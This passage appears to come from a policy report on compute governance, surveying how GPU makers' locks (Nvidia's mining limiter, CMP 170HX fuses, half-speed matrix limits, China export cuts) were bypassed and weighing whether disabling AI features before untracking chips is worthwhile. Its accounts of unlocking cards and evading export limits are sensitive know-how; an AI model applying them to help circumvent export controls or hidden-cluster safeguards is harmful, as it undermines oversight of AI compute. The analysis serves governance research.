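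AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need to crack only one driver to remove the Ethereum mining limiter from every RTX 3060. Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented the limiter's removal.

The handshake didn't help when Nvidia released a test driver that switched the limiter off. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported the lapse on 16 March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that Nvidia had confirmed the mistake, but that people could still download the driver from other websites. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* noted that miners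 still faced major hurdles.

Nvidia put a revised limiter into RTX 3060s made from about May 2021 and extended it to other RTX 30 cards under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Nvidia couldn't fix the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the faulty driver.

The revised version lasted about a year. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed during 2021, and in May 2022 the mining service NiceHash claimed that its software had completely removed the limit from most cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHRv3 (RTX 3050 + RTX 3080 12GB) unlocked 90%* reports that software alone had fully unlocked cards with the first two versions of LHR and had unlocked 90% on cards with the third.

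Ethereum stopped using mining that September. Soon afterwards, users reported that the driver that added RTX 4090 support had also removed the limiter from older cards, according to Digital Trends.

A year's delay may have been enough for Nvidia, since it covered the months when Ethereum mining was most profitable. A registry would need a lock to last much longer. The limiter was also a weak lock because it left the card fully able to mine and relied only on detecting mining.

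### The PlayStation 3 update

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with an option to install Linux, and researchers connected the consoles into cheap clusters. Sony's software let Linux programs use the main processor but blocked them from using most of the graphics chip. The slimmer model of 2009 didn't offer Linux, and on 1 April 2010 Sony released update 3.21, which removed the option from older consoles. The company cited security concerns.

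Owners could refuse the update, but they then lost access to Sony's online service and, in time, to new games. This was a serious loss for gamers, but it hardly mattered to the US Air Force laboratory that was building a cluster of 1,760 consoles. The laboratory could keep its existing machines running, but replacing broken ones was difficult because consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new software and without Linux.

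The update made research clusters harder to maintain or enlarge but didn't shut them down. By early 2011 hackers had published software that let people run Linux again on some updated consoles. Sony sued one of the hackers, George Hotz, and settled with him that spring. In 2018 it agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a lawsuit by owners who had lost the Linux option.

A GPU maker that tried to disable AI features by update would face the same difficulty. Gamers install new drivers so that new games run well, but someone with a hidden cluster could stay offline and keep the old driver. An update can also break a feature unintentionally. In August 2026 a new Nvidia driver stopped mVolt+, a tool that raised the power limit on RTX 50 cards. In *Nvidia's latest driver update breaks mVolt+ overclocking functionality*, Tom's Hardware couldn't establish whether this was intentional. Some owners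 could still raise the limit with another program.

### The CMP 170HX

Nvidia put several layers of locks on its CMP 170HX, and people had a strong reason to break them. It introduced the card in 2021 to sell miners some of its GA100 chips, the design used in the A100 data-centre GPU. The card had 70 working multiprocessors, compared with 108 on the A100, and a retailer in Dubai asked $4,300 for it, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia also hid most of the card's memory, slowed its arithmetic and its connection to the computer, and left out the display output.

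niconiconi, in *All GB/s without FLOPS*, measured 0.39 trillion operations a second for the 32-bit instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Unlocked cards later reached 12.6 trillion, so Nvidia had cut the speed of this instruction to about 1/32. Other arithmetic was less restricted. Separate 32-bit operations reached 6.25 trillion a second and 16-bit arithmetic reached 42 trillion, which left the card with some use beyond mining.

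These limits barely slowed Ethereum mining, which depends on memory bandwidth. The card kept its full bandwidth of about 1,500 gigabytes a second. That allows at most 183 million guesses a second, and the card reached 164 million. Nvidia could therefore severely limit the card for most other work and still sell it to miners.

The locks on memory and arithmetic failed in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that a program called CMP Unlocker raised the 8-gigabyte version to 64 gigabytes and the 10-gigabyte version to 40, without changing the hardware. In November, TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported that a researcher known as Kate had also overcome the fuses.

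| | As sold | Software unlock | Fuse-level unlock | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 or 10 GB | 64 or 40 GB | Up to 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Working multiprocessors | 70 | About 70 | 120 to 126 | 108 |
| 32-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 0.39 | 12.6 | Not reported | 19.5 |
| PCIe speed each way | 1 GB/s | 2 GB/s | Higher with more physical work | 32 GB/s |
| NVLink | None | None | Incomplete | 600 GB/s |

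The software unlock made the card useful for running large models. A post on Nvidia's forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, reproduces tests that someone ran on eight rented cards in July 2026. Each card reached about 163 trillion operations a second in 16-bit matrix multiplication, and together they ran GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, at 30 tokens a second. These are one person's results, and another poster doubted that the cards were practical. Eight cards have 512 gigabytes of memory in total and would cost about $8,800, at about $1,100 each. Sixteen RTX 5090s, with the same total memory, would cost $32,000 at their launch price.

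Some restrictions remained. In the same tests, 8-bit whole-number arithmetic reached only 44 trillion operations a second, although an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The slow PCIe connection is a bigger obstacle to training. When eight cards train a model with 7 billion weights, each card sends about 25 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes at least 25 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. Nvidia left the parts needed for a wider connection off the circuit board, so software can't fully restore the connection. Some users report owning cards with these parts added.

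A fuse is supposed to be permanent. Kate argues that setting another fuse should only make a chip more restricted, but on the GA100 it can also relax a restriction. The flaw is in the chip, so an update can't repair the cards already sold. TechRadar reports that Kate told Nvidia about it before publishing and that the company has not commented publicly.

Kate's method takes between one and 48 hours per card and needs physical work. A cluster of 1,800 cards would take one person between 75 days and nearly ten years of uninterrupted work, though several people could share it and practice would probably make it faster. Of the ten cards she examined, one had only 64 gigabytes of healthy memory. The claim that an unlocked card is faster than an A100 rests on a single test of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, in which the unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations a second and the A100 reached 72.5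 trillion. The test did not measure the matrix units, which do most of the computation in training.

### The half-speed limit on gaming cards

In October 2026, independent developers removed a limit that halved the speed of 32-bit sums on several GeForce cards in the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* points out that Nvidia had published the slower speeds, although Infobae's *Modders duplican el rendimiento de IA de placas de video Nvidia* (2026) says that the company had never acknowledged the limit.

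The unlock shows that the older cards' matrix units could run at full speed all along. The results vary a great deal with the task:

| Measurement | Change after the unlock |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, peak 16-bit rate | From 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second |
| RTX 4090, one owner's matrix tests | 12% to 34% faster in one 16-bit format, up to 20% in bfloat16 |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix test in bfloat16 | 80% faster |
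| Image generation in bfloat16 | 56% to 59% faster |
| Reading a prompt, RTX 30 cards | 14% to 36% faster |
| Generating text | About the same |

Text generation barely changes because it depends on memory bandwidth. Power limits may explain why the RTX 4090 gained so little in its owner's tests. Faster matrix units use more electricity, and a card slows down when it reaches its power limit. The smallest gain reported for an RTX 3090, 25%, came from cards limited to 225 watts. *Modder Unlocks AI Tensor Core Limits* lists gains of 65% to 87% in bfloat16 for eight other cards.

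Games run no faster without Nvidia's limit on some AI work, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 20, 30 und 40*. This is good evidence that a maker can hold back such work without gamers noticing, and it meant Nvidia could keep the limit for years without annoying most of its customers.

If half of the roughly 7 million RTX 4090s and 5090s in the world are 4090s, unlocking all the 4090s would raise the combined peak training speed of both models from the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s to 1.9 million. The owner's tests suggest the practical gain would be much smaller. The 4090s' TPP wouldn't change, because it already counts the faster rate with 16-bit sums. The unlock also has experimental support for the RTX 4090 D. If it works, it could double that card's peak training speed while leaving it below the export threshold.

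The main developer says this approach does not cover Blackwell cards, so the RTX 5090 still runs at half speed. The unlock for older cards works mainly on Linux and can stop a computer from starting. Infobae reports that it voids the warranty, and developers disagree about whether it can damage the card.

### Cuts for the Chinese market

Nvidia has also made slower versions of its GPUs to stay within US export limits. It has published what these cards can do, but generally not how it enforces the cuts.

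| Card | Released | What Nvidia cut | What stayed the same | Likely layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | Arithmetic and memory | Firmware or fuses |
| H800 | 2023 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic | 16-bit matrix speed and memory | Firmware or fuses |
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 | Shader cores, from 16,384 to 14,592 | 24 GB of memory and its bandwidth | Fuses |
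| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | Advertised AI operations, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion a second | 21,760 shader cores and 32 GB of memory | Firmware or fuses |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | Also memory, from 32 to 24 GB, and bandwidth, from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s | 21,760 shader cores | Memory chips on the board, plus the cut above |

Having only eight working NVLink connections would explain the slower links on the A800 and H800. An A100 has 12 connections of 50 gigabytes a second each, and an H100 has 18, so eight would give 400 gigabytes a second on either card.

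These cuts could fail to prevent large training runs even when no one bypassed them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Its engineers arranged the work to reduce traffic between the GPUs, so they did not need to undo the cuts.

For the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia turned off 11% of the shader cores along with their matrix units. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) describes the card's chip as a modified AD102, the design used in the ordinary RTX 4090. The remaining cores give the card a TPP of about 4,707, just under the limit of 4,800. Turning off cores slows games as well as AI. In early reviews in China, the card was roughly 5% slower than the RTX 4090 in games. The slowdown is smaller than the 11% cut because games don't depend on the cores alone.

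The same method would have hurt gamers much more in the next generation. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 with 170 multiprocessors, so Nvidia would have had to turn off 49 of them, and with them 29% of the card's shader cores, to get below 4,800. Nvidia instead kept all the shader cores on the RTX 5090 D and reduced AI performance separately. The 5090 D's advertised rate is 2,375 trillion operations per second. Its dense rate is half that, which at 4 bits per number gives a TPP of 4,750.

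Chinese reviewers who tested the RTX 5090 D at its launch found it essentially level with the RTX 5090 in games. Its AI performance is less well documented. Based on the specifications, running a language model for one person should be just as fast on both cards because they have the same memory bandwidth, but heavy 4-bit work could be up to 29% slower on the RTX 5090 D.

Ordinary training may not have slowed at all on the RTX 5090 D. With 16-bit numbers and 32-bit sums, even the normal RTX 5090 would score only 3,352 TPP. Nvidia could therefore have met the export limit by slowing only the card's faster modes, and the advertised figure doesn't show whether it did. The RTX 5090 D is better evidence that Nvidia can limit a card without slowing games than that it can stop training.

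The V2 is easier to assess because its memory affects nearly all AI work. It can read the 13.5 gigabytes of Gemma 3 27B about 100 times a second, compared with 130 for the original, so its maximum speed at generating text falls by a quarter. Full training on one card is limited to 1.5 billion weights instead of 2 billion. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist's opinion of the card, rather than benchmark results. The columnist says most gamers wouldn't notice a difference from the RTX 5090 at 4K, but the V2 becomes unstable at 8K and hobbyists would notice the difference in AI work.

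Such cuts can be narrow. The RTX PRO 5500, a newer export-compliant card from Nvidia, has 84 gigabytes of memory and the same number of cores as an RTX 5090, but 22% less bandwidth. Its 1,398 gigabytes a second is just below the reported US threshold of about 1,400. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each. That comes to about $34 billion, so these buyers evidently still find the card useful with less bandwidth.

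### Why some locks lasted longer

| Lock | Introduced | First public failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTX 3060 limiter | February 2021 | March 2021 | Under three weeks |
| Revised LHR, first two versions | May 2021 | Full bypass claimed in May 2022 | About a year |
| Removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3 | April 2010 | By early 2011 | Under a year |
| CMP 170HX memory limit | 2021 | By July 2026 | About five years |
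| CMP 170HX fuses | 2021 | November 2026 | About five years |
| Half-speed limit, RTX 20 series | 2018 | October 2026 | About eight years |

Incentives probably explain much of the difference in how long the locks lasted. The layers alone don't explain it, because the half-speed limit didn't depend on fuses yet outlasted the fuses on the CMP 170HX. LHR cost miners money every day, and a program that removed it could attract paying users immediately. The half-speed limit mattered mainly to people who used gaming cards for AI, a small group in 2018.

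The CMP 170HX became a target for unlocking only after its hidden memory became valuable. Used cards sold for around $250 before the first software unlock and for more than $1,000 soon afterwards. A lock that holds while a card is new may therefore fail years later, once AI developers have found a use for old hardware.

A flaw in one card can also help unlock others that share its design. The tools for the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series gaming cards build on research that Jon Pry of Arizona State University published in June 2026 about the security processor in the CMP 170HX, a little-known mining card. If a registry relied on firmware to disable AI features, one such flaw could let people restore them on cards that the registry had stopped tracking years earlier.

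Physical locks limit how many cards someone can restore better than software locks do. Once a software unlock exists, unlocking the 1,800th card takes little more effort than unlocking the first, whereas a workshop has to handle every card that needs new parts. TechRadar quotes the analyst Ken Ashe as saying that one unlocked card is a hack, but ten repeatable ones would be infrastructure. Of these methods, only leaving out the circuit rules out a later unlock, and makers have to do that before the chip is made.

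A company can also abandon its own commercial lock whenever it likes. Nvidia dropped Lite Hash Rate (LHR), its limit on cryptocurrency mining, when mining stopped threatening its supply of gaming cards, and it loosened its limit on video streams. A government that relied on such a lock would need some way to make the company keep it.

Locks with no known bypass are hard to judge. In September 2026 the half-speed limit appeared to have held for eight years, but a month later it had failed on three generations of cards. Hobbyists tend to publish their unlocks to get credit or help with testing, but a smuggler or military laboratory that unlocked an RTX 5090 D would have good reason to keep the method secret.

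## Is it feasible and worthwhile to disable AI features before untracking a chip?

If Nvidia turned off the matrix units in an RTX 5090, the card would lose half its peak training speed and several functions that gamers use. *OHGOOD* suggests disabling features unique to AI training before untracking very high-end chips, but current gaming cards have hardly any such features.

### Six features a maker could disable

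| Feature | What training loses on an RTX 5090 | What games and rendering lose | Removal after manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | Half of peak 16-bit speed | AI upscaling, frame generation and denoising | Needs a fuse or signed firmware planned in advance |
| 8-bit and 4-bit formats | Nothing at 16 bits, half or more of the peak at lower precision | Little so far | Same as for matrix units |
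| 32-bit sums in the matrix units | Up to half of peak speed, often less | Almost nothing | Probably possible in firmware |
| Fast links between GPUs | Nothing, because the card has none | Nothing | Not needed |
| Direct transfers between cards | A little speed | Almost nothing | Driver or firmware |
| Half of the memory | Each card holds half as large a model | Large film scenes and some demanding games | Firmware, or removing memory chips |

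Low-precision formats matter more for running models than for training them. An RTX 5090 reaches 419 trillion operations a second at 8 bits with 32-bit sums, twice its 16-bit rate. Disabling the 8-bit formats would slow developers who train mostly at 8 bits, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, but not those who train at 16 bits. Games can run without low-precision formats. According to Nvidia's white paper on the RTX 50 series, the RTX 3090 has no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point modes, yet the latest upscaling models work on all RTX cards. The change would mainly hurt people who run AI models at home. In conference slides, Nvidia (2025) reports that 4-bit numbers more than doubled the speed of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on an RTX 5090 and halved the memory it needed.

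Removing 32-bit sums would affect gamers the least, but programmers could work around it. The matrix units could add 64 products at a time in 16 bits, and the shader cores could then add these partial totals in 32 bits. Each group of 64 takes 128 operations in the matrix units and one extra addition in the shader cores. At the matrix units' full speed of 419 trillion operations a second, the shader cores would do about 3.3 trillion extra additions a second, roughly 6% of what they can do. Rounding within each group would reduce accuracy somewhat, and the method doesn't work directly with bfloat16 because the card offers only 32-bit sums for that format.

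GeForce cards already lack fast links between cards, so there are none to disable. Nvidia's driver also stops recent GeForce cards from copying data directly to one another over PCIe, so the data has to pass through the computer's main memory. In 2024 a company run by George Hotz, one of the PlayStation 3 hackers, published a modified driver that restored direct transfers on the RTX 4090. Even where the block holds, it slows training only slightly. If eight RTX 5090s process 100 texts of 4,096 tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about 34 seconds and exchanging gradients takes 0.4 seconds. Doubling the exchange time would slow training by about 1%.

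A much stricter limit would have more effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep traffic between chips below 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group. Exchanging the gradients of a model with 7 billion weights would then take 28 seconds instead of less than half a second over PCIe. But the paper rates such on-chip limits as speculative and says new training methods are making them less useful. With the compression used in Covenant-72B, each participant's update for a 7-billion-weight model would be only 100 to 200 megabytes. The limit would also slow games, because a gaming card receives textures and geometry over the same PCIe connection that carries data to other cards.

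Cutting memory hurts both training and rendering. An RTX 5090 has sixteen memory channels, and removing half of its memory chips would leave 16 gigabytes of memory and 896 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, the same as an RTX 5070 Ti. The card could then fully train a model of at most 1 billion weights instead of 2 billion. Repair shops could solder the chips back on, since Chinese workshops already do similar work to enlarge the memory of the RTX 4090. Hiding the memory in firmware would be cheaper, but that kind of lock failed on the CMP 170HX mining card.

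### Games now depend on the matrix units

Nvidia's upscaler, DLSS, lets a game draw each frame at a lower resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the missing detail. At its performance setting, the card draws a 4K frame at 1080p, which has a quarter as many pixels. Frame generation can then add three frames for every one that the game draws. To display 4K at 240 frames a second, the shader cores therefore need to draw only 60 frames a second at 1080p. That is about 124 million pixels a second, a sixteenth of the 2 billion displayed, and the neural networks produce the rest.

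This dependence has grown with each generation. DLSS once used a separate circuit to track how objects move between frames, but Nvidia has replaced that circuit with another neural network. In ray-traced games, a neural network has also replaced hand-written denoisers, which clean up the grain left by tracing only a few rays per pixel. Since 2025 a new programming interface has let ordinary shaders use the matrix units directly, for tasks such as texture compression. In one demonstration, neural versions of materials took up 333 megabytes, compared with 1,110 for the standard versions. A card with less memory would therefore lose more if its matrix units were also disabled.

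Games even train neural networks. Nvidia's Neural Radiance Cache follows some rays for a single bounce and uses a small network to estimate the light from the remaining bounces. The card trains this network on live data during play to suit the scene on the screen. A lock that blocked all training would break this feature. Such a lock would also be hard to build, because calculating gradients consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference.

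Nvidia expects shaders based on neural networks to become the main kind in games. This is partly marketing, since Nvidia sells the hardware for them. Games can still run without that hardware. AMD's FSR 3, a rival to Nvidia's DLSS upscaler, runs on ordinary shader cores, and renderers can use slower denoisers. In 2019 Nvidia sold its GTX 16 series of gaming cards with no matrix units. But a buyer who paid $2,000 for a top card would notice the loss of DLSS at once.

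Nvidia could reduce the damage to gaming performance by leaving some matrix units on. An RTX 5090 has 680 of them. Keeping a quarter would leave 170, close to the 192 in an RTX 5070, which runs the full set of DLSS functions. High frame rates at 4K would probably suffer, but far less than if all the units were off. Nvidia has already slowed AI work on the RTX 5090 D with almost no effect on games, though it has not published how.

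### How much training speed is left?

Without matrix units, a program can still multiply matrices on the shader cores. On a GeForce card, these cores process 32-bit numbers as fast as 16-bit ones, so the program doesn't have to give up precision for speed. The next table uses Nvidia's figures for the gaming card, its RTX PRO white paper for the workstation card, and its data sheet for the H100. The last column shows how many GPUs it would take to finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, assuming 30% utilisation for the RTX cards and 40% for the H100.

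| GPU | Peak with matrix units, trillion FLOP/s | Peak without them, trillion FLOP/s | Share left | GPUs needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 104.8 | 50% | 1,800 and 3,700 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 | 126 | 25% | 770 and 3,100 |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 7% | 290 and 4,300 |

The H100's shader cores reach about 134 trillion operations per second with 16-bit sums, so someone who accepts the rounding errors could keep up to 14% of the chip's speed. All other rates are for 32-bit sums.

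The RTX 5090 would keep so much of its speed without its matrix units because Nvidia has already halved their rate. If someone removed that limit, as developers did on the RTX 40 series in October 2026, the matrix units would provide up to 419 trillion operations a second, and disabling them would remove three-quarters of the card's speed. Disabling them is therefore more worthwhile if the limit is likely to be removed.

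These are peak rates, and the real loss could be larger than half because the shader cores also have to do the steps between multiplications and probably use more electricity per operation. Even so, someone building a hidden cluster could compensate by buying twice as many cards. The extra 1,800 or so RTX 5090s would cost $3.7 million at launch prices and draw about 1 megawatt. A government could afford that, though a small group might not be able to.

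Disabling the matrix units does little to prevent smaller jobs. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 21 hours of arithmetic on an intact RTX 5090 and 42 hours without matrix units. Text generation for one person might not slow down, because Gemma 3 27B needs only about 7 trillion operations a second to produce 130 tokens a second, well within the shader cores' capacity. Reading a 4,096-token prompt would take longer, since the shader cores need at least two seconds and the matrix units could finish in half a second at 16 bits.

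The change would matter more under US export rules. Without matrix units, an RTX 5090 would have a total processing performance of 104.8 × 32, or about 3,350, which is below the threshold of 4,800 for gaming cards and slightly below the score of an unmodified RTX 5080. The card would also no longer count under the 2026 rule on foreign data centres, which includes only chips above the performance limits. The operator of a cluster of 10,000 such cards could then rent computing power to Chinese customers without adding to the total that triggers a licence requirement, although the cluster would have the peak training speed of about 5,000 ordinary RTX 5090s.

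### What would a trustworthy procedure need?

For a registry to use this method, Nvidia would first have to build a fuse into the chip that turns off only the matrix units and can be set after the card leaves the factory. The fuses that turn off faulty multiprocessors are unsuitable because they also turn off the shader cores inside them. Such a fuse is technically possible. The Nintendo Switch, a game console with an Nvidia chip, sets fuses during some system updates so that owners can't go back to older software. Nvidia has not said whether its current gaming cards have a fuse for the matrix units alone, and a chip made without one can't gain one later.

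Someone would then need the authority to set it. If any program could send the command, malware could permanently damage people's cards, so the chip should accept only a command that carries a valid digital signature and names that particular chip. A thief who obtained the signing key could disable many cards, so requiring signatures from two organisations, such as the maker and the registry, would be safer. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that some firms already sell chips with functions they can turn off remotely. A permanent change needs stricter control, though, because nobody can correct a mistake.

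A speed test can't prove that a chip's AI features have been disabled, because the owner could use altered software to slow the chip down. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, so an RTX 5090 needs at least 2.6 milliseconds in its fastest 16-bit mode and at least 10.5 milliseconds with its shader cores alone, but altered software could fake the slower time. The tester would have to read the state of the fuse in a message signed with a key inside the chip, and check that the chip was the one named in the registry. Without the registry check, someone could disable one broken card, test it repeatedly and use the results to untrack a thousand working ones.

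Laboratories should also take some chips apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests of a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand, for chips with built-in security processors. The same method would suit disabled cards. If 1,000 cards had false certificates, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

The chance would be 83% for the 1,800 cards of a hidden cluster. These checks would find faked procedures, but they can't rule out that someone will find a way around the fuse, as a researcher eventually did on the CMP 170HX.

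After closing a chip's entry, the registry should keep a record of the chip's identifier, the date, the function disabled, who authorised the change and the shop's order number. If researchers later found a flaw, investigators could at least work out which cards it affected and where they were first sold. But the shop would still have to keep the buyer's details for years, which weakens the privacy case for disablement.

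CNAS warns that commercial security hardware usually isn't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. Owners of untracked cards would have that access, and nobody would be checking on them.

### Retail cards, workstation cards and retired data-centre chips

A retail card easily meets *OHGOOD*'s condition that the chip must be practical for other work, but disabling its AI features in a shop would take a lot of labour. Staff would have to open each box, put the card in a computer, send the command and test the result. At 20 minutes per card, 1.75 million cards a year would take about 580,000 hours. The manufacturer could do this at the factory for much less, but it would have to know before shipping which cards were going to low-risk buyers. In practice, that means making a separate product with fewer AI functions, as Nvidia did for China.

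In its study of gaming cards and export controls, IAPS recommends that GPU makers look for technical ways to make gaming cards more distinct from data-centre chips, so that regulators can tell them apart more easily. Leaving AI circuits out of a gaming chip would prevent anyone from unlocking them, but it requires a new chip design, and games have made more use of those circuits since the GTX 16 series.

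Workstation cards are better suited to disablement. Disabling the matrix units in an RTX PRO 6000 would cut its peak training speed by three-quarters, while an architecture firm would keep the ray-tracing units and all 96 gigabytes of memory. Many buyers want the card partly for AI, however, so requiring disablement on every card would remove much of its value. A registry could make disablement voluntary, so that a design studio could give up the matrix units to avoid reporting resales, while a studio that also trained models could keep them and stay registered. Few studios might choose disablement, since these cards cost about $8,500 and mostly go to businesses, for which continued registration would be a small burden.

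For retired data-centre chips, the condition is harder to meet. An H100 without matrix units would lose 93% of its training speed but would still be almost useless for games. Its remaining market would be scientific computing. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the shader cores do 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, half as many as the matrix units. Simulations limited mainly by memory bandwidth would lose less than half their speed, because the bandwidth would not change. A university might buy a few hundred such chips at a low price, but it's unclear who would want half a million.

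A stripped H100 would also remain useful for running language models because of its high memory bandwidth. It could still produce up to about 250 tokens a second for one user of Gemma 3 27B at 4 bits. A service with many users would slow down much more, because processing their requests together needs far more arithmetic. The shader cores could produce at most around 1,200 tokens a second in total, compared with 18,000 for the matrix units at 16 bits.

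### When would the benefits exceed the costs?

Disabling a card is worthwhile if

p × r × H > V + C

p is the chance that the card will be diverted, r is the share of its training use that disabling AI features removes, and H is the harm that would be avoided if a diverted card could not train at all. V is the owner's loss and C is the cost of the procedure. Nobody has measured most of these, so the values below are only illustrative.

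Suppose that 1% of cards are diverted, disablement removes half of their training use, the owner loses $300 and the procedure costs $20. Then H must exceed

($300 + $20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $64,000 per card

Disabling AI features on every card sold would be justified only if the expected harm from a cluster of 1,800 cards were at least about $115 million. Disabling them on 7 million cards would cost $2.2 billion.

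| Case | p | r | V | C | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, starting values | 1% | 0.5 | $300 | $20 | $64,000 |
| Diversion is rarer | 0.1% | 0.5 | $300 | $20 | $640,000 |
| Diversion is more common | 5% | 0.5 | $300 | $20 | $12,800 |
| Half of diverted cards get unlocked | 1% | 0.25 | $300 | $20 | $128,000 |
| Owner loses half the card's value | 1% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $20 | $204,000 |
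| A quarter of matrix units stay on | 1% | 0.25 | $50 | $20 | $28,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 in a design studio | 2% | 0.75 | $2,000 | $50 | $137,000 |
| Retired H100 | 10% | 0.93 | $8,000 | $100 | $87,000 |

The results in the table depend most on the chance of diversion. One hidden cluster of 1,800 cards would be only about 0.1% of a year's sales, so the $640,000 row may be closer to the truth for gaming cards in most countries. The $1,000 loss corresponds to an RTX 5090 becoming worth no more than an RTX 5080, which launched at $999 according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Keeping a quarter of the matrix units on looks better than disabling all of them, if it would cost gamers only about $50. The value of r in that row applies only if a programmer could use the remaining matrix units and the shader cores at full speed together, which would be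 difficult.

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because a diverted H100 can do more harm than a diverted gaming card. An H100's peak training speed is 4.7 times that of an RTX 5090, so its threshold is about $18,000 per RTX 5090 equivalent. The threshold for the RTX PRO 6000 is about $57,000 on the same basis.

Opinions about H differ by far more than any of these adjustments. If a hidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has a one in a thousand chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, or about $560,000 per card. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm falls to about $560 per card. The lower figure seems more plausible while companies keep publishing strong models. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so a secret run a third of that size would add little danger. Under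 an international halt to AI development, a hidden run could matter much more.

The formula also treats harm as proportional to computing power, which may be wrong. If a group needs a certain amount of training to reach a dangerous capability, halving its training speed could stop it or only delay it by 100 days.

A very high value of H doesn't always favor disablement either, because the disabled card can still do harm. Destroying a $2,000 card, or never selling it, costs the whole $2,000 but removes all of the risk. With the starting values, disabling the card is better than destroying it only if

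p × (1 − r) × H < $2,000 − V − C

This gives an upper limit of $336,000, so disablement is the best of the three choices when H is between $64,000 and $336,000. Leaving the card alone is better below that range, and destroying it is better above. The range exists only if disablement reduces the card's value by a smaller share than its training use. For the RTX 5090, the shares are 16% and 50%. A retired H100 worth $9,500 would lose 85% of its value, including the cost of the procedure, and 93% of its training use, so it barely meets this condition.

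### Cheaper ways to reduce the risk

The table uses the same method to compare disabling AI features with other measures. Its figures are based on the assumption that 1% of cards are diverted and on rough guesses for how much of the resulting harm each measure would prevent.

| Measure | Cost per card | Share of harm prevented | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop keeps the serial number and buyer's details | $1 | 5% | $2,000 |
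| Purchase limits with identity checks | $5 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Location checks | $5 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Programmable hardware guarantees | $100 | 80% | $12,500 |
| Disabling the matrix units | $320 | 50% | $64,000 |

Sale records and purchase limits do well because they cost little. Even if records prevented only 1% of the harm, they would be worthwhile at $10,000 per card. Both are easy to evade, but a registry can start using them immediately, and they don't damage anyone's card.

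Location checks can help against smuggling but not against a cluster in the country of sale. They would be more useful for retired data-centre chips. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. A later location check could have shown that the chips had moved, but nobody would have had a reason to run one if the registry had untracked the chips after the inspection.

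Programmable hardware guarantees would let a chip enforce or prove limits on its own use. In FlexHEG, the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a security processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving it. The processor could, for example, count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a set limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block needs a signed licence and stops part of the chip when the licence runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100.

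Such a system could replace a permanent fuse with a limit that an authorised party could change. A render farm might use cards that are not licensed to train large models, then sell them to an AI laboratory that obtained a new licence. A regulator could also tighten the limit if training methods improved, whereas a fuse would keep the card at the limit chosen in 2026. CNAS suggests capping the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed and letting the exporter update the cap.

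No one can buy a chip with these guarantees yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to spread. The $100 in the table assumes that security adds 5% to the price of an RTX 5090, and the 80% assumes that the security works well. The FlexHEG design would pass all of a chip's traffic through another processor, and the paper notes that nobody has established how much this would slow the chip.

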